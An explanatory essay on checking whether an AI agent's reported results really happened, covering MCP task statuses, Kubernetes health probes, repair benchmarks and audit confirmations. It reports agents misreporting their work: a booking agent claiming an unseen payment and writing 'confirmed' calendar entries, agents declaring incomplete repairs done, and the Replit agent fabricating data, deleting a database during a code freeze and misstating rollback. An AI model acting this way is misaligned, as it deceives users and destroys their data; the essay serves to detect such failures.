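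Sometimes nobody in the company can check the final result directly. A refund, for example, ends in the customer's bank account, which the shop can't see. The best evidence the shop can get is the payment company's record, so even a good check leaves some doubt. By contrast, in a file transfer where the same program runs on both computers, the program can inspect both copies.

### When intermediate records still help

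Earlier checks are still useful under this argument. Saltzer and colleagues consider a network that loses one packet in a hundred. If a program sends a file of n packets and checks only at the end, the chance that the whole file arrives is 0.99ⁿ. The expected number of attempts is 1/0.99ⁿ, which is about 2.7 for 100 packets and about 152 for 500. Resending lost packets along the way makes the transfer practical, but the final check is still needed to determine whether it worked.

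Queue records also save effort by showing how far each job got. If 3 of 200 refunds are missing, the shop can look up the last stage each one reached, which is much faster than investigating the whole system. A job in the dead-letter queue needs a correction, while a job that never entered the queue suggests a fault in the outbox or the relay.

Queue records are also useful before a retry. If a request is in the queue, it is still pending, and sending it again would probably cause a duplicate. A retry could also cause a duplicate when there is no entry, because entries can disappear for any of the reasons given above.

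### A rule for "still processing"

A job that is still processing has neither succeeded nor failed, so a checker needs a rule for how long to wait and what to report. The following steps work for most services:

1. Save the job's identifier and the time of the request.
2. Set a deadline, using measurements of how long such jobs usually take.
3. Read the job's status at the interval the service recommends, or subscribe to a notification of changes. Treat a notification as a reason to read the record, because it may arrive late, twice or not at all.
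4. When the job reaches a final status, compare the truth source with the postcondition.
5. If the deadline passes first, read the truth source once more. If it still doesn't settle the matter, return "unknown", with the last status and the time of the read.

The last read should be of the payment company's records, even if the shop keeps its own status for each job. A worker that crashed after sending the refund may have left the shop's status permanently at "processing".

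The agent can write its report before the result is known. If most refunds settle within five days, it can stop waiting after half an hour and write, "I requested an £80 refund at 10:02. At 10:32 the payment company still listed it as pending." This is accurate and shows that the refund is unsettled. The checker keeps monitoring the refund for the rest of the five days, and a person takes over if it hasn't settled by then.

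### Tasks in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. Its 28 July 2026 revision moved Tasks, a feature that gives tools a common way to report unfinished work, from the experimental core into an official extension (Model Context Protocol, 2026). In the older design, a client could make a call that blocked until the result was ready. MCP replaced this with polling.

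Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* specification, the client (the software around the agent) declares that it supports tasks. When the agent then calls a slow tool, the server may return a task instead of a result. The task has an identifier, a status, a suggested polling interval and a lifetime. In one example, the interval is five seconds and the lifetime is an hour. The client checks the status with `tasks/get` until the task reaches a final state, and should save the identifier so that it can continue after a crash. The server can also send notifications, each containing the task's full state.

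The server must store a task durably before returning it, so if a client has a task's identifier, the server has a record of the job. But the reply containing the identifier can get lost, and because the protocol has no method for listing tasks, the agent then can't tell whether its request arrived.

There are five statuses. For a refund, none of them settles the postcondition by itself:

| Status | Meaning | What it leaves open |
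|---|---|---|
| `working` | The server is processing the request | Whether it will succeed |
| `input_required` | The server needs an answer, such as a user's confirmation | Whether anyone will provide it |
| `completed` | The tool returned a result, which may be an error | Whether the refund exists and is correct |
| `failed` | An error occurred in JSON-RPC, the message format that MCP uses | Whether the refund went out before the error |
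| `cancelled` | The request was cancelled before completion | Whether part of the work had already taken effect |

The `completed` status is the easiest to misread. The specification includes an example of a completed task whose result is "Failed to process request: invalid input", with a field called `isError` set to true. The specification deliberately reserves `failed` for faults in the protocol, to keep them separate from faults in the tool's work. As a result, a program that reads only the status will treat this example as a success.

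A `failed` status also doesn't prove that the action failed, because the server may mark a task as failed once its lifetime has passed. If the developer kept the one-hour lifetime from the example, a refund that takes three days could appear as failed after an hour and still go through. The server may later delete the task, and a request for it may then return "Task not found", which shows only that the server no longer has the record. Developers can set a longer lifetime or none.

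The server has to acknowledge a request to cancel a task, but it doesn't have to stop the work, and the task may still end as `completed`.

The Model Context Protocol recommends tasks for tools that wrap an outside service with its own job numbers. The server creates a task when it creates the outside job, and marks the task `completed` when the job finishes. If a developer marks it `completed` as soon as the outside service returns 202, the agent will see `completed` for a job that is still in a queue. A final status never changes, so if the job is a refund and the bank returns it a week later, the task will still show `completed`. A checker can use the task identifier to find the job, but has to get the refund's outcome from the payment company.

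### How a booking became "confirmed"

A status without evidence can spread from the agent's text into other systems, where it looks like a record. Baek and colleagues published a step-by-step trace of one such case. An agent had to book flights on a website through a browser tool, pay for them, and add them to a calendar. The tool didn't show the new page after each click, so the agent had to request a snapshot of it.

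| Step | What the browser tool showed | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The payment page, with a "Pay" button | Prepared to pay |
| 2 | Advice to take a snapshot to see changes | Clicked "Pay", then waited without taking a snapshot |
| 3 | No message about a completed payment | Wrote that it could see a dialog confirming the payment |
| 4 | After the agent handled the supposed dialog, the same payment form and "Pay" button | Carried on |
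| 5 | No reservation page | Clicked something else, waited, and wrote that it could see the reservation details |
| 6 | Nothing to support the reservation | Created two Google Calendar events with a reservation number, flight times and the status "confirmed" |
| 7 | Nothing to support the reservation | Told the user that the booking was complete and both flights were in the calendar |

The agent should have stopped when the snapshot in step 4 showed the payment form still on the screen. The form gave no reason to believe that the payment had succeeded, though it didn't prove that the payment had failed, since the page might not have updated. The agent should have marked the result "unknown" and opened the website's list of bookings.

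The trace shows how the error spreads, but it comes from a single run, and Baek and colleagues don't report how often agents did the same. They also found that flight booking was the only scenario in which agents sometimes showed that they knew they were in a simulation, which may have made them less careful.

Step 6 put the claim, which until then had existed only in the agent's own text, into a calendar, a separate system that people use to plan their travel. A checker that read the calendar would find two events with the right flights, as the agent had reported. A colleague might rely on these events to book a hotel, and a second agent might use them to arrange a taxi. The calendar would look to both like independent confirmation of the booking, although its only source was the agent's unsupported claim.

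The postcondition for the whole task has to cover both systems:

C(S′) is the condition that the website lists a paid reservation for the requested flights and the calendar contains those flights with the same reservation number.

In this run the second part might hold, but the first part is unknown, so the overall verdict is "unknown". Checking the website after payment would have caught the problem before it reached the calendar. If the user wants the flights in the calendar straight away, the agent can enter them as "tentative", with a note that the payment is unconfirmed and a link to the booking page, so readers can see what still needs checking. The software can change the entry to "confirmed" once the reservation appears on the website.

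## Health probes after a repair

When an agent repairs a server, whether the repair worked is judged by how the running service behaves. Unlike a database row, which stays the same until something changes it, a service can work now and fail in ten minutes without anyone touching it.

Suppose a shop's checkout starts returning errors and sets off an alert. An agent restarts the service, sees "healthy" on its health page, sees the alert clear and reports the incident resolved. The cause is a new release that opens a database connection every four seconds and never closes it. The service can hold 200 connections, so it fails again about 13 minutes after every restart. The agent read the health page and the alert correctly, but the restart did not fix the checkout.

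### Liveness, readiness and end-to-end probes

Monitoring programs usually run health probes at regular intervals. Three kinds matter after a repair:

- A *liveness probe* tests whether the process is running and can make progress. Repeated failures normally lead to a restart.
- A *readiness probe* tests whether the process can take requests now. If it can't, users' requests go to other copies of the service.
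- An *end-to-end probe*, or *synthetic transaction*, does what a user would do, such as placing a test order and confirming that it was saved correctly.

Many companies run their services on Kubernetes, a system that manages containers (packages holding a program and the files it needs). Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes three built-in probes, including a startup probe that delays the other two while a slow program loads. Typically, the liveness probe tests only the program, while the readiness probe also tests the services the program depends on, such as the database. Neither places an order, so a checkout that charges the wrong price would pass both, and the shop has to write its own end-to-end probe to catch the error.

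A built-in probe can also pass on very little evidence. In Kubernetes, an HTTP probe passes on any status code from 200 to 399. A TCP probe passes if the port opens, even if the program then closes the connection immediately. If the health page redirects to a different host, Kubernetes counts the probe as a success without following the redirect. It also treats a probe that nobody has configured as a success, so an agent that finds no failing probes should check that the service has probes configured.

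### One reading after a restart

Kubernetes has five main timing settings:

| Setting | Default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `initialDelaySeconds` | 0 | Seconds between the container's start and the first probe |
| `periodSeconds` | 10 | Seconds between probes |
| `timeoutSeconds` | 1 | Seconds to wait for an answer |
| `successThreshold` | 1 | Successes in a row needed to pass after a failure |
| `failureThreshold` | 3 | Failures in a row before Kubernetes acts |

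With these defaults, one successful probe marks a container as ready, but it takes three failures in a row to mark it as not ready. If the checkout breaks just after a successful probe, the next three probes fail roughly 10, 20 and 30 seconds later, and the agent can still read "ready" until the third failure.

Occasional errors can go unnoticed for much longer. If each probe has a 2% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance that three given probes in a row all fail is 0.02³, or 1 in 125,000. With a probe every 10 seconds, Kubernetes would take about 15 days on average to mark the container as not ready. This tolerance makes sense for managing traffic, because one slow answer shouldn't take a server out of use, but it makes the "ready" status poor evidence that a repair worked.

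A healthy reading is even less informative soon after a restart. Kubernetes' *Configure Liveness, Readiness and Startup Probes* includes a demonstration server whose health page returns 200 for the first ten seconds and 500 after that. Kubernetes probes the page every three seconds, so the probes at 3, 6 and 9 seconds pass and the one at 12 seconds fails. Kubernetes eventually restarts the container, and the cycle begins again. An agent that restarts this server and reads its health page five seconds later will get a 200 every time. Kubernetes counts restarts, so a checker can detect the loop by comparing the counts at the start and end of a longer period.

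*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) shows how one good result can mislead an agent. In an artificial variant of one of its repair tasks, an outside process restored the database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. Across 17 runs, agents reported the fault resolved in 11 and unresolved in 6. In all 11 false reports, the agent had made a test write that succeeded just before the fault returned. Another test a few seconds later would probably have failed. On the ordinary version, the agents repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

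### How many probes to run

If a fraction p of requests fail, independently of each other, the chance that n probes all pass is

P(all pass) = (1 − p)ⁿ.

For p = 2% and n = 30, this is 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55. A checkout that loses one order in fifty would therefore pass thirty probes in a row more often than not. To have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure, the checker needs

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

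which comes to 149 probes for p = 2%. At Kubernetes' default interval, that takes about 25 minutes.

| Requests that fail | Probes for a 95% chance of seeing a failure | Time at one probe every 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 minutes |
| 2% | 149 | 25 minutes |
| 1% | 299 | 50 minutes |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 8 hours 19 minutes |

By the same formula, thirty passes with no failures are reasonable evidence against a failure rate above about 10%, but only weak evidence against a rate of 2%.

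Real traffic gives much larger samples. If customers send 100 requests a second and 2% fail, the shop's logs will show about 120 failures in the first minute. The checker should read this error rate but also run its own probes, because a broken firewall may stop requests before they reach the logs, and few customers place orders at 4 a.m.

But failures are often not independent. Two of the tasks that Fu and colleagues built involve a service that stalls every minute. Suppose the stall lasts 1.2 seconds, or 2% of each minute. A probe that runs exactly every 10 seconds tests the service at the same six moments in each minute. The chance that one of them falls within the stall is 6 × 1.2 / 60, or 12%, so the probe has an 88% chance of never detecting it. Varying the interval at random avoids this.

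The leaking checkout breaks the assumption in another way. Its failure rate is close to zero for 13 minutes and then close to 100%. A checker that ran one probe a second could finish 149 probes in the first two and a half minutes, and all of them would pass. The number of probes and the length of time they cover both matter.

### "Healthy" while one agent still serves

Some health pages can report "healthy" while the fault that the agent was supposed to repair is still there. The software company Solace sells Agent Mesh, a product for running AI agents, and one of its components runs several agents and workflows in the same process. According to Solace's *Monitoring Your Deployment*, the component's health page normally returns 200 and "healthy" if at least one of them is still serving. If nine out of ten agents have failed, the page returns the same response as if all ten were working, without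 naming the failed ones.

Solace did this deliberately, because Kubernetes uses the page as a liveness probe. Reporting a failure would restart the whole component and interrupt the agents that still worked. The one exception is when an agent or workflow has stopped reading its request queue. The page then returns 503, because only a restart will get it reading again.

The design works for deciding whether to restart a component, but it can mislead someone checking a repair. Suppose the shop's refund agent stops responding, and a repair agent restarts the component. The other agents start but the refund agent does not, and the health page still returns "healthy". Solace recommends checking a startup log entry that lists how many agents and workflows were configured, attempted and started. If fewer started than were attempted, something failed. The list of agents visible on the network should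 also include the refund agent. Sending that agent a small test task would be a more direct check, since an agent can start correctly and stop working later.

A health page can also be out of date. Gabrail (2026), in *Why Self-Reported Node Health Checks Fail on Edge Device Fleets*, describes a logistics firm with forty devices in its distribution centres. After two weeks, half had stopped working while their dashboards stayed green. An engineer inspected one and found that its worker thread had died days earlier, but its web server kept returning "ok" from a file written at startup. Gabrail, who sells courses on the subject, doesn't name the firm, so the story is hard to confirm, but the fault is easy to reproduce.

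He recommends probing from another machine and rejecting any answer whose timestamp is more than 30 seconds old. But in his improved health page, the web server adds the current time to each answer, so the timestamp would be fresh even if the worker had died. A separate value, the time when the worker last finished a job, is the useful evidence, though it also becomes old on a quiet night when there are no jobs. A test order solves both problems because it gives the worker a job to finish.

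### Gray failure

A health page can be current and complete but still wrong about what users experience. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017), a study of incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud, defines a *gray failure* as one in which at least one user, whether a person or another program, encounters a problem that the system's own monitor does not detect.

| | Users see no problem | Users see a problem |
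|---|---|---|
| **Monitor sees no problem** | Working normally | Gray failure |
| **Monitor sees a problem** | Early warning or false alarm | Detected failure |

Gray failure is particularly harmful because nothing triggers a repair. In one Azure incident, a virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents) lost its network connection. The monitor relied on heartbeats, regular signals that the machine was running. The machine sent these over a local channel to its physical host, which forwarded them, so they never used the broken connection. The monitor therefore recorded the machine as healthy except when the customer rebooted it, which didn't fix the fault.

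In another incident, a storage server was nearly full, but a bug hid this from the program that assigned new data to servers. The program kept sending it data until the server crashed. After a reboot the server looked healthy even though the cause was still there, so the program sent it more data and it crashed again. Eventually a failure detector took it out of service, which increased the load on the remaining servers. Some of those then failed in the same way, and the failures spread.

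A probe can also miss a failure because of where it runs. The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020), a commentary on this work, gives the example of a service that passes every probe inside the data centre while users have spent an hour trying to get through an overloaded firewall. Kubernetes' HTTP probes can miss this kind of failure because they normally go straight to the container's internal address, bypassing the route that users take.

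Users can also encounter a fault more often than a simple probe does. Huang and colleagues consider a data centre with n central switches, one of which is dropping packets. If handling a user's request involves m messages, each sent through a switch chosen at random, the chance that at least one goes through the bad switch is

1 − ((n − 1) / n)ᵐ.

If one of 4 switches is bad and each message is independently routed through a random switch, a user-level transaction that sends 20 messages has a 99.7% chance of using the bad switch. A probe that sends one message has only a 25% chance. The transaction is therefore a more sensitive test, and it is closer to what the shop cares about.

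Huang and colleagues recommend monitoring several signs of health and having probes imitate what users do. They warn that too many probes can add load to a system that is already struggling, which is another reason to count failures in real traffic.

### The Three Mile Island relief valve

Control room operators at Three Mile Island Unit 2, a nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania, made a similar mistake on 28 March 1979. The official account is the October 1979 report of the presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny. Shortly after 4 a.m., pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open.

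A light on the control panel showed that the power used to open the valve had gone off, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's position, much as "restart completed" shows what an agent asked for. The valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes and drained cooling water from the reactor, and part of the core melted.

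Other instruments could have exposed the error. The pipe leading away from the valve reached 285°F (about 140°C), and an emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign that the valve was open. Pressure rose in the tank that collected the escaping water, and an alarm indicated high water in the sump of the reactor building. The operators dismissed the temperature partly because the pipe usually ran hot, which they attributed to a small leak. A reading from the previous day would have helped them judge how unusual 285°F was. A checker needs the same kind of baseline for a repaired service, such as its usual error rate and number of open connections.

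### How benchmarks decide that a repair worked

Benchmarks for incident-repair agents break a running application on purpose, let an agent repair it, and then test the result. Their designers must define recovery in terms a program can check, and these definitions have become stricter since 2025.

| Benchmark | A repair counts if | Is a cleared alert enough? |
|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab (2025) | Every service is up afterwards | No, but the test is similarly weak |
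| ITBench (2025) | The alert clears | Yes |
| SREGym (2026) | The fault is gone and the system is healthy, including users' requests | No |
| SRE-Marathon (2026) | The symptom goes away and stays away, or the faulty code or setting is verifiably corrected | No |
| Incident-Arena (2026) | The service works under traffic for three minutes and passes checks on durability, data and permitted changes | No |

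The descriptions of AIOpsLab and ITBench come from Fu and colleagues. The agent that restarted the leaking checkout would probably have passed both benchmarks. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study's finding that a program that just keeps restarting containers can clear the alert in 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems without fixing the defect. A cleared alert should therefore not count as recovery by itself, though one that keeps firing is good evidence that something is still wrong.

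SREGym has 90 problems, and Clark and colleagues check both the success rate of users' requests and the state of the running processes. Agents repaired between 40.4% and 78.5% of the failures. The highest rate came from Stratus, an agent designed for incident repair, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its repair rate was 83.3% on 34 problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, but 59.0% on 13 problems with new kinds of failure, such as disk errors.

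A successful repair doesn't show that the agent understood the fault. When an agent's initial diagnosis was wrong, its repair still passed in 22% to 62% of cases, depending on the agent and whether unrelated disturbances were present. Some agents matched a familiar symptom to a common remedy, while others kept trying until something worked. Someone should separately check any cause named in an incident report before relying on it to prevent the next incident.

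*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a continuous stream of about sixty faults in an hour, with roughly six active at a time. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in the main test. The best overall score, which also credits grouping alerts and finding causes, was 41.3 out of 100. These figures partly reflect the time limits. Each fault disappeared after four to twelve minutes, and the agents ran only once every two minutes, for at most 110 seconds. The agents also used fairly inexpensive models.

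The benchmark removes each fault at the end of its set time but doesn't credit the agent for this. Outside benchmarks too, a service may recover after a restart only because a surge of traffic has ended. Recovery can also lag behind the right repair. In one run, an agent undid a faulty release at minute 65, and the health probe was passing again by minute 70. A check at minute 66 might have led the agent to abandon a repair that was working.

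Fu and colleagues' benchmark has the most demanding checks of the five. It has 20 tasks on three applications, including an online shop and a chat service. After the agent finishes, the benchmark sends fresh traffic for 180 seconds and measures errors, response times and completed work. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to confirm that the repair lasts, and checks that the agent hasn't damaged data or made forbidden changes. Fu and colleagues confirmed that a known good repair passes every task and that doing nothing fails.

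Across 3,000 runs, 38% passed. Pooled over all reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its runs, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, and the lowest-scoring model, Muse Spark 1.3, passed 26%. In the published gate counts, 2,129 runs passed the three minutes of traffic, but only 1,139 of those also passed the other checks. Some of the remaining 990 failed because the agent had made forbidden changes, not because the repair had stopped working. These counts are approximate because the paper reports 1,861 failures in one table and 1,948 in another.

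Of the 1,948 failures, 782 had a repair that didn't survive a restart or the next trigger, and in 756 the agent finished while the service was still outside its normal limits. Some failures are in both groups. On tasks with several faults, agents made only part of the required repair in 595 runs. They declared the work complete in 549 of these, although only 15 of the 595 passed.

In 672 of 1,638 runs, the agent took all the right actions but still failed. In about half of those, the service had not recovered when the agent stopped, sometimes because jobs were still backed up in a queue, but more often because the fault had left duplicate or inconsistent records that also needed repair. In most of the others, the agent broke a safety rule, for example by raising a limit too far after setting it correctly.

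Simply taking longer did not help. Agents that finished within two minutes of the last correct action passed 72% of the time, compared with 19% for those that took ten minutes or more. Waiting itself is probably not harmful, because an agent that sees problems is likely to stay longer. But many agents also kept changing the system, and they passed 53% of the time, compared with 70% for those that made no further changes. During an observation period, the agent should leave the system alone unless a probe shows that something is wrong.

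More reasoning did not make much difference either. For the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose only from 39% at the lowest setting to 44% at the highest, while the average cost of a run more than doubled.

### A sound recovery check

For the leaking checkout, a checker can write the postcondition over a period instead of a single moment. If t₀ is the time of the repair, then:

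Throughout the period from 2 to 32 minutes after the repair, customers must be able to place correct orders, the error rate must be normal, and the number of open connections must not be climbing.

The first two minutes give the service time to start. The next thirty are more than twice as long as the leak takes to bring the checkout down. Nobody can test every moment in that period, so the checker samples it:

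1. **Save a baseline.** Before the repair, record the symptoms, the release that is running, the number of restarts and the usual error rate.
2. **Probe from outside.** Use a machine outside the shop's network and the same web address as customers, with a probe that the repairing agent can't change.
3. **Place a real order.** Buy a test item with a test account about every 12 seconds, varying the interval. This gives about 150 orders in half an hour, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a 2% failure rate.
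4. **Require fresh evidence.** Give each order a new number, then confirm in the database that the order exists, has the right price and was created in the last few seconds.
5. **Watch real traffic.** Compare its error rate with the baseline, and extend the period if there are too few customers for a useful comparison.
6. **Look for the original fault.** Confirm that the release with the leak is no longer running and that the connection count stays level. If it is safe to do so, restart the service once more to see whether the repair survives.

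A test order breaks the rule that a readback should only read, but it does no harm here because placing an order can't stop a connection leak. The shop still has to keep test orders out of its warehouse and accounts.

If the probing machine loses its own internet connection, the result is "unknown". Kubernetes also uses "unknown" for probes that could not complete, and takes no action until another probe succeeds or fails.

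Checking for the original fault can show whether the repair worked long before the half-hour is over. Two minutes after the restart, every test order would still succeed, but the service would have about 30 unclosed connections and be adding 15 a minute. The agent could report that the checkout was working again but the leak remained, giving an engineer about 11 minutes to undo the release.

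## Records the acting party can write

The recovery check for the leaking checkout depends on a probe that the repairing agent can't change. This is hard to arrange for many other tasks, because an agent with permission to do a task can usually also write to the company's record of it. An agent that issues refunds has to update orders, and an agent that fixes code can normally edit the tests. Taking these permissions away would stop the agents from doing their work.

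An agent's record can be wrong even when the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose its instructions are to call the refund tool and then mark the order "refunded". If the tool returns "200 OK" and the bank later refuses the payment, the agent has followed its instructions, but a checker that reads only the order will count the refund as successful even though the money never arrived.

### Direct and proxy records

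A *direct record* is the state the task is supposed to change. A *proxy record* usually accompanies the effect but can exist without it. The same field can be either, depending on the task. For example, an order's status field is a direct record when a manager asks an agent to correct the status, but a proxy when the manager asks it to refund the customer.

| | The agent can write it | The agent can't write it |
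|---|---|---|
| **Direct record** | The amount on deal D-4417, when the task is to change that amount | The payment company's entry, when the task is to issue a refund |
| **Proxy record** | An "email-sent" tag in the CRM | A "delivered" notice from the email provider |

Write access does little to weaken a direct record as evidence, because the agent can make D-4417 show £18,500 only by making the change the manager asked for. It weakens a proxy record most, because the agent can write that record whether or not the effect took place.

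The email tag comes from a real check. At Anythoughts.ai, a company that builds agents for small businesses, an agent logged "email sent" for every contact in its queue for four days, and nobody replied. Wu, in *Why Our AI Agent Kept Lying to Us*, traces this to a badly configured sender address. The email provider accepted each request with "200 OK", but a mail server further along rejected the message. Wu's team added a check that runs 30 minutes after the task and looks for the tag:

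```
return crm.contactHasTag(taskId, 'email-sent');
```

Wu doesn't explain what sets the tag. If the agent sets it after each "200 OK", the new check would have passed every failed email, and the 30-minute wait would have made no difference. If another program sets it when the email provider reports a delivery, the check is much better, although its code is identical.

The check can also miss an email that was sent. The team's checks later found a CRM update that a rate limit had silently dropped. If the dropped update were the tag itself, the checker would find no tag even though the customer had received the email. Wu's example retries the task when the tag is missing, so the customer would get a second copy.

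Wu's team also now counts a task as successful only if the CRM shows that the agent contacted the person and the email provider shows a "delivered" event. Wu calls these two independent signals, but the provider's event is more useful because the provider writes it, and it would have exposed the original fault. If the agent makes the CRM entry after every accepted request, requiring that entry as well catches no additional false successes and can cause an email that arrived to be counted as a failure. With these checks, a task that used to take two tool calls takes four to six.

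### The Replit database

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit deleted Jason Lemkin's database and wrongly told him that a rollback was impossible. The case also involved invented records. Lemkin was building an app on Replit, which then used one database for previewing, testing and production, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*. So nothing separated the agent's development work from the live data. Heise online also reports that the data was real but the app was a demonstration, and that Lemkin lost about 100 hours of work.

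According to TechTarget, the trouble started before the deletion, on 17 July, Lemkin's eighth day with the agent. He complained that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports" and objected to false reports about a unit test, a small automatic test of one part of a program. Athrappully (2025), in *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, reports that he found out when a batch job failed and he pressed the agent to explain.

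On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the whole database during a code freeze, when he had forbidden changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted production data, in a statement that NDTV reproduces. The loss is usually given as records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. According to Tom's Hardware, that figure comes from the agent's own admission, so it is the agent's claim rather than a count taken from the database.

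Accounts differ on when the agent invented the other records. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, writes that the agent deleted the executives' records and then fabricated 4,000 users "to cover the damage". The fullest collection of Lemkin's posts is an article from The Register, reproduced in full in the AI Incident Database as *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). In that article, Lemkin complains about fake data before the deletion. The 4,000 fictional people appear later, undated, among other errors he listed in a video. At least some of the fake data therefore can't have been an attempt to hide the deletion. The agent could have fabricated the 4,000 users after the deletion, but the posts don't support Huang's claim that it did so to cover the damage.

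On 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked after all. Fortune (2025) credits Lemkin with recovering the data, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. The Stack points out that Replit's own quick-start guide described rollbacks as covering database changes. SaaStr, Lemkin's company, later blamed the agent's wrong advice partly on its lack of access to Replit's backup documentation. Checking the platform's list of saved versions would have settled whether the rollback would work, without changing anything.

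### What a row count would have missed

The published accounts don't establish whether the 4,000 fictional people were added to the table that used to hold the 1,206 executives. If they were, the result of checking that table would depend heavily on which check was used.

| Check | Verdict after the replacement |
|---|---|
| The table isn't empty | Holds |
| The table has at least 1,206 rows | Holds |
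| The table has exactly 1,206 rows | Does not hold, but would if the agent had invented 1,206 people |
| Every executive in a saved copy is still in the table, with the same details | Does not hold |
| The change log contains no deletions that Lemkin didn't request | Does not hold |

Lemkin needed to know whether his executive records were still in the table. The table is a direct record of that, but its row count is only a proxy, because the agent could add rows without restoring any of those records.

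A checker can compare a backup from before the deletion with the current table, record by record, to see which executives are missing and what their rows contained. Someone can also use the backup to restore those rows. But the comparison covers only two moments, so it can't show whether the agent created the fictional people before or after it deleted the real ones.

The database's change log would settle the disagreement between Huang's account and the posts, because its entries are in order. Many databases write each insertion, update and deletion to a log before they change the tables, so that they can recover from a crash. The log wouldn't show why the agent did anything. If the agent, the app and Lemkin all used the same database account, it also couldn't show which of them had made a particular change.

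The agent must not be able to alter either of these records. Under Replit's current rules, the agent can't modify the production database, but if it deletes a column from the development database, the column can later disappear from production too. Replit's *Data recovery* describes how users can restore a production database to an earlier point in time. Users can also schedule a daily snapshot, a complete, separate copy of the database.

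### Peregrine Financial Group

Auditors faced the same difficulty long before AI agents, because the companies they examine usually keep their own books. Peregrine Financial Group was a futures broker, a firm that holds customers' money while they trade contracts for later delivery. Its founder and head, Russell Wasendorf Sr., took more than $215 million of that money and hid the loss for years with forged bank records.

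The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013), filed against Peregrine's bank, describes Wasendorf's fraud. Peregrine eventually claimed to hold more than $200 million of customers' money at U.S. Bank, but the average balance from 2005 was about $15.7 million. Wasendorf forged bank statements with Photoshop and inkjet printers, and told the bank to discuss the account with nobody at Peregrine except him and his assistant. The complaint's claims against the bank are allegations, but Wasendorf pleaded guilty, and a court sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

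Roth (2012), in *Testimony of Daniel J. Roth*, told the Senate that the forgeries included bank statements, deposit tickets, receipts and printouts of online balances. Roth was president of the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry body that examined Peregrine. Peregrine's ledgers, monthly accounts and customer statements were also false because they drew on the forgeries. An examiner could therefore have found that the ledger matched the bank statement without learning whether the money was there.

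The usual protection is a *confirmation*, in which the auditor asks the bank directly for the balance. NFA did this in 2010 and 2011, but posted its requests to a PO box listed on a letter supposedly from the bank. Wasendorf had rented the box. Peregrine's outside auditor made a similar mistake. CFTC (2013) found that she let Peregrine's staff prepare the request and identify the recipient, then posted it to the box herself. Posting it herself gave no protection because Peregrine had supplied the address.

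According to the complaint, a bank employee filled in NFA's 2011 confirmation form with the real balance, $7.1 million, and returned it to NFA. She also told Wasendorf and gave him a copy. He sent NFA a falsified version with a balance of $218,650,550. A press report relayed in RCM Alternatives' *PFGBest Update* describes the false version as a fax from a number that investigators believed Wasendorf controlled. Roth's testimony mentions only the inflated figure.

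Because the two answers differed by $211 million, the National Futures Association (NFA) should have recorded the verdict as "unknown" and called the bank on a phone number the bank itself had published. Instead, the false answer seems to have replaced the true one. NFA later commissioned an outside review of its audits. It accepted all 21 recommendations, which included training its staff to be more sceptical (National Futures Association, 2013).

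The fraud ended when NFA changed how it confirmed bank balances. In June 2012 it told Peregrine that it would use a web-based service, which Peregrine had to authorise. Wasendorf authorised it on Sunday 8 July, a week after receiving the request. The next day he attempted suicide and left a note admitting the fraud. NFA then had Peregrine's staff go to the bank and bring the manager into a conference call. Peregrine had reported about $380 million of customers' money, just over half of it at U.S. Bank. The manager said the actual balance there was about $5 million.

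The true figure came from a telephone call, and the new channel mattered because Wasendorf could no longer answer in the bank's place. He could still delay the check by withholding permission. Roth told the Senate that a planned rule would remove this obstacle by giving regulators view-only online access to the bank accounts. They could then look up a balance at any time without asking the broker or the bank, and compare it with the broker's daily report.

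### How auditors keep control of a confirmation

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's *AS 2310* (2023) is the current US standard for confirmations in public company audits. It applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. According to the Federal Register (2023), the board replaced its earlier standard partly because inspections and enforcement cases kept finding auditors who had failed to keep control of the confirmation process.

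The auditor has to select the items to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies. The auditor also has to make sure each request is correctly addressed, which neither NFA nor Peregrine's auditor did. If the bank sends its reply to somebody else, such as the company, the auditor must ask the bank to reply directly to the auditor. If no direct reply arrives, the auditor has to treat the request as unanswered and look for other evidence.

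The PCAOB lists signs that someone may have intercepted or changed a reply, such as its coming from a different address than the one on the request. Auditors may use an intermediary to carry requests and replies electronically, unless the company could override the intermediary's controls, for example because it owns the intermediary. They may also skip the exchange of letters and look at the balance directly, for example on the bank's secure website.

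Another auditing rule that carries over well to AI agents concerns how the question is worded. An auditor confirming a bank balance can write "the balance is $218 million, do you agree?" or can leave the amount blank for the bank to fill in. The PCAOB notes that the blank form may give more reliable evidence, though fewer recipients will answer. If a person or a language model has to confirm an agent's refund, "What refunds does this order have?" is better than "Did the £80 refund go through?" because the recipient has to look up the order to answer it, whereas they could answer the £80 question without checking.

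Some audit confirmation requests ask for a reply only if the recipient disagrees. The PCAOB treats the absence of a reply as much weaker evidence than an explicit answer. Likewise, the absence of a bounce message is weak evidence that an email was delivered.

### Five questions about a check

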